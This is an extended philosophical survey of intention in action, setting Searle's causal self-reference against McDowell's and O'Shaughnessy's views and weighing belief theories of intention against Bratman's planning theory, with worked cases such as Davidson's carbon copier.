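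McDowell says he is not directly assessing the philosophical purposes for which Searle thinks his theory is needed. One of those purposes was to exclude deviant causal chains, and McDowell's account seems able to exclude some of them too. For example, Chisholm's nephew never began to carry out his plan to kill his uncle, so on that account his intention never became an intention in action.

A better argument against the view that walkers intend their particular limb movements is that competent walkers have no idea how their hips and knees are moving at a given moment. By Anscombe's test, they are therefore not moving their joints in those ways intentionally. McDowell suggests that the woman intentionally moves as walking requires, or as stepping over that obstacle requires. Her skill in walking settles which movements those are, without her having to think about them. O'Shaughnessy made another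 point about cases where people do have intentions about their limbs. Someone placing a foot carefully on uneven ground intends to *move her foot* in a certain way, which is something she does, whereas in Searle's formula she intends that the foot should move.

Searle has more room to reply than McDowell's description suggests. He allowed Princip's intention in action to include striking a blow against Austria as well as moving a finger. So he could say the woman's intention in action includes getting to the other side by moving her legs as walking requires. But then he no longer needs the remains of the prior intention to explain where she is heading, and his account becomes much more like McDowell's.

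Searle makes the body part of what a person intends in every physical action, since the content of the intention always includes a bodily movement. McDowell argued instead, in *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010), that the content is what the person would say to express the intention, such as "I am crossing the street," which doesn't mention legs. A woman crossing the street needs her legs and the skill of using them, but they are not part of what she intends.

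### Intention as the acting itself

McDowell also rejects Searle's idea that an intention in action is one component of the action. He thinks the woman's intention in action just is her crossing the street, described in a way that brings out its psychological side. He adapted this view from O'Shaughnessy's book *The Will* (1980).

O'Shaughnessy held a dual aspect theory of the will, on which willing is a single event with psychological and physical aspects. According to *The Will and the Body*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, this event begins as a striving, before any muscle tenses. He compared it to a bud that grows into movement if all goes well. As McDowell explains the theory, "willing" applies to the whole of what a person does in using her power to move, including the bodily part. Similarly, nobody would divide a smile into a friendly part and a part in which the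 mouth moves.

O'Shaughnessy did not extend this theory to intention. Animals in general can move their limbs at will, but he thought only some have intentions. He concluded that intending is something additional, which starts the willing and guides it from outside, and he couldn't see how an intention could be *in* an action.

McDowell thinks this conclusion doesn't follow. He suggests that intention may be a special form that willing takes in certain animals. He borrows Anscombe's example of a cat creeping towards a bird with its belly to the ground. The cat is plainly after the bird, and this is a fact about how it is moving. It need not be a fact about a further event that makes the cat move. People, unlike cats, can reason about what to do. But McDowell agrees with Aristotle that when someone reasons about what to do now, she draws her conclusion by beginning to act.

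Someone can decide today to take the 8.28 bus tomorrow. McDowell describes such an intention for the future as a potential action biding its time. It becomes an action, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, provided the person knows that the time has come, hasn't changed her mind, and meets no obstacle. Once Davidson had accepted pure intending, he thought that an intention of the same kind was also present during action. McDowell starts instead with intention in action, and explains intention for the future as something that becomes it.

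McDowell's view includes the body in intention more literally than the others in this section. The woman crosses the street with her body, and her intention in action is her crossing the street. It doesn't follow that she has to feel her body, because although McDowell requires her to keep track of her progress, she can do that by looking. His view also doesn't give the body a special status. He suggests in a footnote that if a person's intention is in the movement of her arms as she saws through a tree, it might also be in the falling of the tree. And if picturing the Eiffel Tower is an action, then on this view the intention in action is the picturing, which involves no limb.

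O'Shaughnessy put the body into willing and kept intention out of it, so his claim about bodily awareness doesn't carry over to intention.

### Failed actions and intentions never acted on

On McDowell's account, nobody can have an intention in action without acting, but the action need not be completed. If a bus hits a woman halfway across the street, it is still true that she was crossing it, just as someone can truthfully say, "I was baking a cake, but I was interrupted." McDowell uses this point against George Wilson, who thought that an intention in action is special because it is directed at one particular action. Until the woman reaches the other side, there is no completed crossing for her intention to be directed at, and once she gets there, she is no longer carrying out the intention.

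The hospital patient with the strapped arm is a harder case, since she doesn't get halfway. Searle says that she has an intention in action that fails. McDowell's view suggests that she never has one, because he says that an intention for the future becomes an intention in action only if nothing prevents the person from acting. He could instead use O'Shaughnessy's metaphor and say that she has begun to act, because her shoulder tenses. This second reply is less convincing for the woman who became paralysed overnight and doesn't know it. No muscle responds when she tries to get out of bed, so it would be strange to say that she was getting out of bed.

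Disjunctivists about intending accept that such people aren't acting. They hold that someone who intends to raise her arm now is either raising it or in a defective condition, which we can understand only as falling short of raising it. Merely intending is then a defective form of acting. This account is modelled on disjunctivism about perception. Searle held that seeing a truck and hallucinating one could involve the same kind of experience. Disjunctivists about perception say that these are different kinds of state, even if the person can't tell them apart, just as a wax apple can look exactly like a real one without being a kind of apple.

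That is a fair point about what people can tell, but it doesn't explain what successful and failed attempts have in common. Suppose the patient tries to raise her arm twice, once with the strap on and once after the nurse has removed it. Her shoulder tenses both times, and up to that moment her brain may have been doing exactly the same thing. Searle's simple explanation is that she had the same kind of intention both times and the strap frustrated it once. A disjunctivist can agree about the patient's brain but deny that the state the two attempts share is an intention. The disjunctivist then has to explain why a state that has the right aim and normally leads to the right movement isn't an intention. Cases of total failure therefore seem to favour Searle.

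Intentions that nobody acts on are less of a problem for McDowell. If the committee member changes her mind on Thursday, her intention was a potential action that never became an actual one. It was still an intention, just as a caterpillar eaten by a bird was still a caterpillar, even though a full explanation of what a caterpillar is has to mention butterflies.

Michael Thompson (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) is in the minority who think that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, though he allows that the progress may be too slight to remark on. People do say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it. Thompson's view also explains why we learn from "She is beating eggs because she is making a cake" what she intends as well as what she is doing.

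The encyclopedia entry raises several difficulties for this view. Someone can plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, so it is hard to see what progress she could be making today. Another person intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turning. If he is still making progress towards that goal, he is making progress towards something he can no longer do, and only his intention seems to connect his walking with it. McDowell can deal with the blink, since an action can bide its time without making progress. But both philosophers have trouble with a diner who intends to have either a drink or dessert, but not both, because it isn't clear which action she is on the way to or which one is biding its time.

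Thompson's view doesn't treat the body as part of intention as such. The progress is towards whatever the person intends to do, and it can be under way while she sits still.

### Skilled activity without a represented goal

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, objected that much skilled activity involves no represented goal. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought such activity has its own kind of intentionality, which he called motor intentionality. As Searle reports the argument, Dreyfus's favourite example was tennis. A good player in a rally doesn't represent the stroke she is aiming for, and needn't know in advance what a perfect swing will feel like. Dreyfus held that her stroke has conditions of improvement, since it can get better or worse, but no conditions of satisfaction. He also denied that the player experiences herself as a subject dealing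 with separate objects.

Searle answered that Dreyfus had confused how an activity feels with what counts as success in it. If a man walks to the door without thinking about it, then does it again while concentrating on every step, the two walks feel different, but each succeeds only if his intention in action causes his body to move as he was trying to move it. Searle also counts conditions of improvement as a kind of conditions of satisfaction, because a tennis player can succeed or fail in making a better stroke. He adds that a racket may come to feel like part of the player's arm, though it has no nerve endings.

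This is a good answer to anyone who argues that there is no goal because the player doesn't experience one, but a weaker answer to the claim about representation. By "representation" Searle means anything that sets conditions for success or failure, and he says that on this definition the term applies trivially. Dreyfus could accept that the player represents something in this weak sense and still maintain that nothing in her mind specifies the stroke before she makes it.

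Evidence from brain damage suggests that skilled movement involves more representation than Dreyfus allowed, and of a more practical kind than a thought about a goal. Pacherie describes a patient whom Melvyn Goodale and colleagues studied in 1991. She could not recognise objects by sight, but when she reached for one, she shaped her hand accurately to its size and shape before touching it. Patients with damage to a different visual pathway recognise objects but reach and grasp badly. So the nervous system seems to use detailed information about the target of a movement even when the person can't identify it. The evidence doesn't show that this information belongs to the patient's intention, since it could be part of the unconscious control of her hand.

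Dreyfus comes close to making the body a part of intention, because he thinks the player's skilled response to the ball is what makes a tennis stroke purposeful. Even if this is true of her strokes, it may not be true of her decision to enter a tournament next month. A beginner, who has to think about her grip and elbow, may well be more aware of her arm than an expert is.

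## The theory that intention is a kind of belief

A tennis player who has decided to enter a tournament next month also believes that she will be playing that weekend, and she will say so if a friend invites her to dinner. The strong belief theory holds that her intention is this belief, whereas the weak belief theory holds only that she could not have the intention without the belief. Philosophers often call both theories cognitivism about intention.

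The player may also believe that she will lose in the first round, but she doesn't intend to lose. So belief theorists have to explain why only some of a person's beliefs about her own future are intentions.

### What turns a belief into an intention

The simplest answer is that the person also wants to do the thing. On Robert Audi's version, someone who intends to enter a tournament believes that she will enter it and has a desire that guides her towards doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the belief and the desire might be unrelated. Wayne Davis answered this by requiring her to believe that she will enter *because* she wants to. But then her belief only registers what her desire is leading her to do, and plays no part in getting her to do it.

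Gilbert Harman proposed in 1976 that an intention is a conclusion of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. He thought the aim of all reasoning is to make a person's beliefs fit together and explain one another. If intentions involve beliefs, practical reasoning has this aim too. But people also do things for no particular reason, such as drawing a face in the margin of a newspaper, and it is hard to see what reasoning led to that.

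By 1986 Harman was defining intention by its effects instead of its origin, as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself motivate and guide action. The player's belief that she is going to play leads her to look up the deadline for entries. Her belief that she will lose may affect how much she packs, but it doesn't lead her to take steps towards losing. Kieran Setiya holds a similar view, and adds that the belief also covers why one will act.

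David Velleman tried to explain how a belief could have this power. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he argued that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once the player expects to enter, she can satisfy that desire by entering, whereas staying at home would prove her wrong about herself. Her expectation therefore tends to make itself true. He defined an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that arises from a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as such. He later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own desires.

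In *Intending is Believing* (2018), Marušić and Schwenkler defend a strong belief theory on which intentions differ from other beliefs in their grounds. Suppose two students both say, "I am going to fail this exam." One has not studied enough. The other thinks that failing will impress someone he is in love with. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, both believe they will fail, but the lovestruck student's belief is also an intention because he holds it in light of what makes failing seem worthwhile. The students could even cite the same fact, such as the difficulty of the exam, if one took it as a sign that he would fail and the other as a chance to make a point.

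On this account, a person can intend something without consciously deliberating. If someone asks the person drawing in the margin why she is doing that, she can answer "No reason." The question is still about the point of the drawing, not about evidence that she is drawing.

Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* (2020), defends a weak belief theory, on which nobody can intend to do something without believing that she will do it, but the belief is not part of the intention. He compares this to a planet, which must orbit a star even though the star is not part of it.

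Clark's main argument against the strong theory uses Sarah Paul's example of Anna, who is in the same situation as Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Anna considers the damage her love affair is doing and concludes that she will end it. She is sincere, but she is so passionate about her lover and loathes her husband so much that she will not even try. Clark thinks that Anna believes she will end the affair but does not intend to, because she was never really *going to*, in the sense that a pan of pasta was going to boil over until someone turned down the heat. For Clark, an intention is a state of being headed towards an action, and the person must also have a belief that settles what she will do rather than predicting it.

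Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies that Anna's belief was just as weak as her intention. If someone says that a friend is trustworthy but won't trust him when much is at stake, she doesn't strongly believe it. Schwenkler concludes that Anna never held her belief strongly, because she gives it up as soon as she has to act on it, although she has learned nothing new. But the strength of a belief may not depend on what a person is willing to do, since a man who goes on smoking may still be certain that smoking is bad for him.

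Schwenkler's counterexample to Clark is more convincing. A man decides to drive to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge closed long ago. He fully intends to go, but anyone who knows about the bridge would deny that he is going to go there.

### Velleman's expectation and Searle's formula

Velleman's expectation represents itself as bringing about its own fulfilment, much as Searle's prior intention represents itself as causing an action. Suppose the committee member intends to raise her arm when the chair calls the vote. On the two theories the content of her intention is roughly this:

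- Searle: *this prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes my arm to go up.*
- Velleman: *I will raise my arm, and this expectation, which I have because I want it to come true, will lead me to do so.*

Searle introduced causal self-reference to capture what he thought belief and desire leave out of intention, but Velleman put nearly the same self-reference into the content of a belief.

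The case of the forgetful committee member is the best support for Searle's analysis, but it does not favour him over Velleman. On Velleman's theory, she expected on Monday that this very expectation would lead her to vote for the motion. She did vote for it on Friday, but for a new reason, so the expectation as a whole was false. Velleman can therefore agree with Searle that she did not carry out Monday's intention.

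A belief can also refer to itself as a cause without being an intention. Someone who has read about the placebo effect might believe that she will recover from an illness because this very belief will help her. As Clark points out, she is still only trying to get the facts about her recovery right. Searle himself held that memories and visual experiences refer to their own causes, and he gave both the same direction of fit as belief. So a philosopher could accept Searle's formula and still hold that the state with that content is a belief, since two states can have the same content but differ in mode.

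Searle could instead appeal to direction of fit, which separates the shopper's list from the detective's. Velleman replies that there are two ways of accepting something as true. When the detective accepts that the man is buying butter, he aims to reflect the truth, and Velleman calls this kind of belief receptive. When the shopper accepts that he is buying butter, he aims to create the truth, and Velleman calls this kind directive. The shopper, like the detective, is wrong if no butter goes into the basket.

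If the shopper's intention is a belief, it should be false when he comes home without butter. Clark objects that people don't talk this way. If a guest intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, nobody calls her intention false, just as nobody would call her preference for the parlour false. Schwenkler replies that people do say she was mistaken in thinking she would sleep in the parlour. He suggests that "false" sounds odd because it implies there was evidence against the intention, and intentions are not supposed to rest on evidence. He may be right, but Clark can also explain why people say she was mistaken, since on his theory a belief accompanies her intention, and that belief was false.

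Neither Searle's formula nor Velleman's mentions a feeling in the arm. James's patient felt nothing in his arm but believed that he had raised it, so a belief theorist can readily accept that he intended to raise it.

### What people say about their intentions

Paul Grice supported the belief theory with an imaginary conversation. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend says he will enjoy it. The man adds that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that he should have said he would go if he was not in prison. Grice concluded that someone who says without qualification that he intends to do something implies that he does not doubt he will do it.

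Anscombe noticed that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do such-and-such", which is also how they express a belief about the future. Marušić and Schwenkler think the simplest explanation is that the intention and the belief are the same state. They add that "I intend to go to the party" resembles "I believe it's raining", because people tend to say both when they are not quite sure.

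In *Why Cognitivism?* (2018), Levy argues that none of the usual arguments for the belief theory is compelling. A five-year-old who says "I am going to be prime minister" is expressing a wish, but nobody infers from this that wishes are beliefs. Levy also questions whether people who express an intention are asserting anything. Some philosophers hold that a person who says "I have a splitting headache" is expressing her pain, much as she would by groaning, rather than reporting a fact about herself. If so, "I am going to get up" might express an intention in the same way.

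Levy follows Davidson in suggesting that, even if an expression of intention is an assertion, the belief might come from the saying and not from the intending. Listeners assume that people believe what they assert, so when a guest says that she is just going to get up, they assume that she expects to, whether or not intending requires it. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature and held that a speaker can cancel it. Levy's example of such cancelling is "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it," which sounds normal.

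Levy compares this with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining," which is absurd to think as well as to say. If intending entailed believing, it should be just as absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will do it, but it is at least unclear that this is absurd. Anscombe described a man who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to.

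Marušić and Schwenkler ask how anyone could express an intention if, as Davidson thought, "I will do it" expresses only a belief. Levy thinks the sentence may express the intention directly, which would answer their question. His account also fits the conversation about the concert, because the friend complains about what the man should have *said*. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, adds that a golfer facing a difficult putt would not naturally say "I am going to make it" and would more likely say she was going to try. So the way people talk seems to be weak evidence for the belief theory.

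### Plans, consistency and knowledge

A friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He answers by thinking about how expensive the journey is and whether he would enjoy himself, not by looking for evidence about how often he goes to weddings. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that if deciding to go simply is coming to believe that he will go, this easily explains why thinking about the cost can answer a question about the future. They concede that there are other possible explanations, such as that Daniel decides to go and then infers from his decision that he will.

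Defenders of this theory also argue from the way people plan. Petra intends to be in Paris in February, so she arranges to meet friends there and books a bicycle tour to Versailles. This would be puzzling if she thought it an open question whether she would be in Paris. Velleman similarly asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he is agnostic about it. Levy answers that other people rely on what Velleman has told them, not on his intention. Petra can make tentative plans, such as booking a hotel room that she can cancel, so long as she thinks there is a reasonable chance that she will be in Paris.

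Another argument starts from consistency. Someone who intends to travel to New York this afternoon, and also intends to travel to San Francisco then, is irrational if she believes she can't do both. If intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, she has three beliefs that cannot all be true, which would explain why her intentions are irrational.

Belief theorists have tried to explain in the same way why people who intend an end should intend the means that they think necessary. Suppose someone intends to go to New York but has no intention of buying a ticket. Brunero sets out the explanation in three steps:

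1. *I will travel to New York this afternoon.* (On the belief theory, she believes this because she intends it.)
2. *I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.*
3. *I intend to buy a ticket.*

If she believes the first two statements, rationality requires her to give up one of them or to believe the third. But she might believe the third statement when it is false. Her beliefs would then be consistent, and she still would not intend to buy a ticket.

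Brunero raises a further problem for belief theorists who say that people who doubt they will succeed intend only to try. In his example, a man wants to lift a heavy log off his porch but isn't sure he can. He believes that he will lift it only if he bends his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them. He is plainly irrational. But if he intends only to *try* to lift the log, his intentions are not irrational, because he can try without bending his knees. So belief theorists who give this defense seem to lose the explanation of such irrationality that made their theory attractive. Marušić and Schwenkler instead treat both the intention and the belief in such cases as conditional.

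Belief theorists also argue that if intentions are beliefs about what we are doing, this explains how we can know what we are doing without observation. Levy objects that this explanation would also give us knowledge of what we *will* do. A woman who picks up a camomile teabag by mistake while making breakfast tea is still making breakfast tea, because she can notice the error and change the bag. Her belief about what she is doing is secure partly because it can remain true despite such mistakes. Her belief that she will visit a certain café the next time she is in Paris is less secure, because she may forget or change her mind.

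A belief theorist could reply that only some beliefs about the future amount to knowledge. Levy allows that someone on the way to a cafeteria may know that she will have soup, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to limit practical knowledge to such safe cases. That charge seems unfair, since any account of how people know about the future has to distinguish safe cases from risky ones. Levy's arguments do show that the belief theory lacks strong support. He claims only this, and recommends withholding judgement on the theory.

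### Licensed wishful thinking

Grice objected to the idea that deciding to do something is coming to believe that one will do it. On this view, the person who decides has no prior evidence that she will act and forms the belief because she finds the action attractive, which Grice said would make decision a case of "licensed wishful thinking". He held instead that she infers what she will do from the state of her will and what she knows about her abilities, so that her belief rests on evidence.

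Clark objects that a person can make this inference without having the intention. An employee would love to tell off her boss but thinks it would be foolish. She knows that her self-control is poor, and infers from the strength of her desire that she will do it sooner or later. She has the desire and a belief based on it, but she only expects to tell off her boss and doesn't intend to.

Velleman accepts that intentions form without sufficient prior evidence, but denies that this makes them irrational. Once the tennis player has decided to enter the tournament, she is aware of her decision and knows that she tends to do what she decides, so she has evidence for her belief from the moment she forms it. Critics reply that the same reasoning would permit a reckless leap of faith by a man at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that he can jump across, but knows that he will succeed if he believes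 he will. Setiya answers that a person may form such a belief without prior evidence only if she knows how to do the thing in question, as the tennis player does and the man at the chasm does not.

Marušić and Schwenkler think that evidence cannot settle the question so long as the matter is up to the person deciding. On their view, Daniel's reasons must show that *going to the wedding* is worthwhile, not that it would be pleasant to believe he is going. This seems to separate him from a wishful thinker who believes it won't rain on her picnic because she would hate it to, since she has no control over the weather.

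But someone may not follow through even when the matter is up to her. Suppose a woman who has broken ten resolutions to stop smoking makes another. Marušić and Schwenkler say that she can treat evidence of difficulty as a reason to try harder, and need not give up her belief that she will stop. That is good advice for keeping a resolution. But if an insurer offered her a cheaper policy with a heavy penalty if she were still smoking in a year, she would be unwise to sign without considering her record, however firmly she had resolved to stop. So she seems to have both a commitment to stopping and an estimate of whether she will, and the two can differ. Clark accepts this and says that she has two kinds of belief about the same question. Someone who rejects the belief theory would say that she has an intention and a belief.

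### Expecting to trip

Michael Bratman raised a different objection to Velleman, which he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general motive to do what they expect themselves to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should be motivated to do so. But people who expect to trip usually take more care.

Velleman can say that expecting to trip isn't an intention, because the expectation doesn't arise from a desire that it come true. But Bratman's objection is about what motivates people, and tripping would satisfy Velleman's general desire for self-knowledge just as entering a tournament would. Velleman might add that the desire not to fall is much stronger. But then a person who expected to trip should still feel some slight pull towards tripping, and most people would probably deny that they do.

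Other belief theorists avoid the problem because they don't rely on any such general motive. Setiya counts a belief as an intention only if it has the power to motivate and guide action. This gives the right result but doesn't explain why only some beliefs have this power. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that the belief that one will trip rests on evidence, whereas an intention rests on practical reasoning.

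Side effects are a harder test of their view. Suppose Petra knows that flying to Paris will contribute to global warming, and she considered this before deciding to fly. Her belief that she will contribute to global warming then seems to come out of her practical reasoning, but she does not intend to contribute to it. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that practical reasoning relates actions as means and ends. Petra will both buy a ticket and contribute to global warming because she is flying to Paris, but only buying the ticket is a means of getting there. Her contribution to global warming is a result of the flight.

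This answer distinguishes what Petra intends from what she merely foresees, but it doesn't explain how a belief could move her to buy the ticket. Someone who thinks beliefs alone never move anyone will want to add a desire. Marušić and Schwenkler reject this picture of belief as purely intellectual and dispassionate. They think believing something can require commitment and motivation, especially when the matter is important to the person.

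### Reasons for acting and reasons for believing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief was that reasons for intending are generally quite different from reasons for believing. Clark illustrates the difference with Maggie, a boxer who has never lasted three full rounds against her next opponent. Her record is a reason to believe that she will go down in the third round. Now suppose a gambler offers her money to go down in that round, which she could use to pay for her mother's medicine. The offer gives her a reason to go down, but it doesn't look like evidence that she will.

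Velleman answered Davidson by arguing that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, which is reasoning about what is true. Most other belief theorists consider this unnecessary. Clark, and Marušić and Schwenkler, say that beliefs can have two kinds of support. Maggie's record supports her belief that she will go down if she *predicts* it, while the money supports that belief if she *decides* it. They can cite Anscombe, who held that reasoning towards an action differs in form from reasoning towards the truth of a conclusion. But Anscombe may have concluded that intention contrasts with belief, not that it is a special kind of belief.

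Marušić and Schwenkler's answer is consistent, but it means we learn less about intention from calling it a belief. A belief that someone holds because of money for medicine, and may keep despite evidence that it will be hard to make true, differs from most beliefs in the respects that matter most to Davidson's argument. Bratman could accept all this and reserve the word "belief" for states that answer to evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler concede that the disagreement might then be merely verbal, but they think this is because Bratman's own theory is really a belief theory.

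### Plans without belief in success

Bratman set out his planning theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He agreed with many belief theorists that intention is more than desire. Petra may long to go to Paris and do nothing about it without being irrational. Once she intends to go, however, it would be irrational for her to ignore how she will get there or to make plans that conflict with the trip. Bratman took the state that plays this role in planning to be distinct from both belief and desire.

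Such a state is useful because people cannot always think clearly when the time comes to act, have projects that take years, and need to coordinate with one another. Petra can start with an incomplete plan and fill in the details as February approaches.

This role does not require Petra to be certain that she will reach Paris. Bratman required only that her plans be consistent with her beliefs, so she should not plan a trip she believes to be impossible. The role does not require any feeling in her body either, and computer scientists have used the theory to design software agents.

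Marušić and Schwenkler think that Bratman's demand for consistency between intentions and beliefs counts against his own view. A person can rationally imagine rain while believing that it is sunny, because imagination does not aim at truth. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that if her intentions have to be consistent with her beliefs, then intentions must have the same standard of correctness as beliefs, namely truth.

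The demand for consistency may have another source. Suppose a homeowner tells a builder to put a door in a certain wall and also to leave that wall untouched. Instructions are neither true nor false, but hers are inconsistent, and it would be foolish to give both because the builder cannot carry them both out. Similarly, Petra's plans have to be consistent with her beliefs because she means to carry them out in the world as she believes it to be.

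Bratman has to explain why an intention should affect what a person ought to do next. He denied that intending to do something is simply an extra reason for doing it. If it were, someone could make a bad decision and then cite that decision as a reason to go ahead. In his 1987 book, he argued that people get more of what they want in the long run if they keep their plans consistent and take the steps those plans require. Critics replied that a habit can be useful in general without being rational on every occasion. Bratman later argued that consistent plans are also part of governing oneself, which he took to be valuable in itself.

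Another difficulty is that people sometimes pursue two goals they know they can't both achieve. Suppose a collector bids in two auctions, knowing that the rules forbid anyone to win both. If he wins the first, he wins it intentionally. If it follows that he intended to win it, then by the same reasoning he also intended to win the other, and his intentions were inconsistent with his beliefs. Bratman's solution is that the collector intended only to try to win each auction. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman then needs one state for intending to win and another for merely aiming to win, although both seem to be present when someone acts "with the intention" of winning, in the ordinary sense of that phrase.

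The planning theory is more convincing about intentions for the future than about unplanned actions. A woman who catches a cup as it falls from a table acts intentionally but has no time to plan, and Bratman allows that some spontaneous actions may not involve intention. A belief theorist can say that her case and Petra's have a belief in common, since the woman believes she is catching the cup and Petra believes she is going to Paris.

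## Cases of intending without believing, and surveys of how people judge them

If someone can intend to do something without believing that she is doing it or will do it, both the strong and the weak belief theory are false. Donald Davidson thought this was possible, and described a man writing on a stack of paper with carbon sheets between the pages, so that the pressure of his pen copies his words onto the pages below. The man wants ten legible copies and presses hard, but he doubts that the writing is reaching the bottom of the stack. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, quotes Davidson's verdict that if the man is in fact producing ten copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally".

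In Kieran Setiya's case, a patient recovering from paralysis isn't sure whether she can clench her fist, though in fact she can. She tries with her hand anaesthetised and behind her back, so she can neither feel nor see the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may not believe that she is clenching her fist, yet she seems to be doing so intentionally, and clenching it is just what she intends.

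Another case, based on an example of Michael Bratman's, involves a future action. A woman intends to post some bills on her way to work, but she knows how forgetful she is and doesn't believe she will do it. In Bratman's own example, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but suspects he will go onto autopilot and ride past.

These people doubt different things. The copier knows he is moving his pen but doubts the effect, the patient doubts the movement itself, and the forgetful woman doubts that she will even start. Some replies work for only one of them.

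### A tenth copy with a 30 per cent chance

Suppose Nora, a clerk, has used the same kind of carbon paper for years. The first nine copies always come out. The tenth comes out 30 times in 100 if she presses as hard as she can, and twice in 100 if she writes normally. She needs ten copies, has paper for one attempt, and presses as hard as she can. She seems to intend to make ten copies, but it would be unreasonable for her to believe she will, since she knows she will probably get nine.

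Gilbert Harman and David Velleman would reply that Nora intends only to *try* to make ten copies. She is certain that she is trying, so she has the belief that their theories require. But suppose she faced this situation 100 times and made ten copies in only 30 of them. If she intended only to try, she did what she intended all 100 times, yet in the 70 failures it seems that she did not. David Pears and Hugh McCann both raised this objection. Harman could answer that her desire for ten copies, not her intention, goes unfulfilled those 70 times. But trying to make ten copies is just pressing on the paper with the aim of making ten copies, and that aim looks very much like the intention he wanted to do without.

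The reply works even less well for the woman with the bills. If she forgets them, she won't even try to post them, so anyone who doubts she will remember should also doubt she will try.

A more promising reply is that belief comes in degrees. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident than she would otherwise be that she will do the thing. When Nora decides to press hard, her confidence rises from 2 per cent to 30 per cent. The woman with the bills might go from almost no confidence to 50 per cent. Setiya's suggestion seems right in both cases, and it is hard to think of a clear counterexample.

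However, Nora is also 70 per cent confident that she *won't* make ten copies, and she certainly doesn't intend that. Her 30 per cent confidence that she will make them doesn't measure her commitment either, since she is pressing as hard as she can. Pressing hard might also raise, from 1 per cent to 40 per cent, her confidence that she will tear the top sheet, although she doesn't intend to tear it. So a rise in confidence may accompany her intention, but something else must make it an intention. That is compatible with a much weakened version of the weak belief theory, but it does not support the strong one.

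Marušić and Schwenkler would add that Nora's intention is conditional. She intends to make ten copies provided that the tenth sheet takes the print, and she fully believes that she will make ten copies on that condition. But she could believe this just as firmly if the chance of the tenth sheet taking the print were one in a million. A woman who buys a lottery ticket is equally certain that she will win if her number comes up. Marušić and Schwenkler can reply that practical reasoning supports Nora's belief but not the ticket-holder's. In that case, Nora's intention differs from a mere hope mostly because of the practical reasoning, and very little because of the belief.

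### Making ten copies before they exist

Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe question whether the copier lacks the belief. Michael Thompson and others argue that "I am making ten copies", like "I am crossing the street", can be true long before success is assured, so the copier can know this while doubting that he will succeed.

This is convincing if the copier can check his work. If he finds that the bottom sheet is blank, he can write on it again, and it is natural to say that he was making ten copies all along and the first attempt went badly. Nora has only one attempt. In 70 cases out of 100 her tenth sheet stays blank throughout, and it seems more accurate to say that she was making nine copies. As Kneer points out, some descriptions of actions require more than a start. A swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was not crossing the Channel, and someone who is getting no closer to the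 library is not walking towards it.

Thompson argues that success in one-attempt cases is too lucky to be intentional. Kirley, in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, argues that this defense of Anscombe fails. Kneer, however, does think luck matters. In his example, Mary sets out to make exactly 57 legible copies on a stack of 100 sheets, thinks she will probably fail, and succeeds. Kneer calls this a lucky accident. He says Davidson's copier is different because making ten copies is fairly easy for him, whatever he may believe about it. Kneer even argues that the copier knows he is making ten copies. The copier hesitantly believes he is, and on some theories of knowledge a reliably true belief can amount to knowledge even if the believer has no confidence in it. For example, an exam candidate who always gets a certain answer right may know it while feeling that she is guessing.

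That is a reasonable defence of Anscombe against Davidson's original example, in which only the man's confidence is low. It doesn't cover Nora's case, because her chances of success are low too.

In any case, luck affects whether Mary made 57 copies intentionally, not whether she intended to make them. If she had not been aiming at exactly 57, she could not have succeeded by luck. The same is true of Nora in the 70 cases where she fails. Even if Thompson is right that nobody does anything intentionally without knowing it, someone could still intend to do something without believing that she will do it.

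The case of the bills is also a problem for this reply. At breakfast the woman has not begun to post anything, so she has no action in progress to know about. Thompson holds that intentions for the future are also about actions in progress. But she doubts whether the bills will ever get into a postbox, and he would need to explain why getting them there is not what she intends.

### A belief that needs no evidence

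Kietzmann (2019), in *Does intention involve belief?*, argues that both sides have overlooked a difference between two kinds of belief. Ordinary beliefs need evidence to justify them, but the belief involved in an intention is first-personal, and Kietzmann thinks the objections to the belief theory fail once we recognize this. On this view, Nora believes in the first-personal way that she will make ten copies, and her record with the carbon paper could not show this belief to be unjustified.

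This may well explain why people don't collect evidence about themselves before they decide what to do. But Nora has plenty of evidence, and she accepts it. If her boss rang to ask whether he would have ten copies by noon, she would mislead him by saying yes. Kietzmann has to say that she believes she will make ten copies and also estimates that she probably won't. If the belief doesn't affect what she tells her boss or what she would bet, it has few of the effects beliefs usually have.

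It might still affect how she plans, and Velleman thought belief was indispensable to planning. Bratman disagreed. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, describes Bratman's example of a rescuer who is determined to succeed in a difficult operation but is agnostic about whether he will. Bratman took cases like this as a reason to explain the role of intentions in planning without assuming that intentions involve belief, though he did not think they conclusively refute the belief theory.

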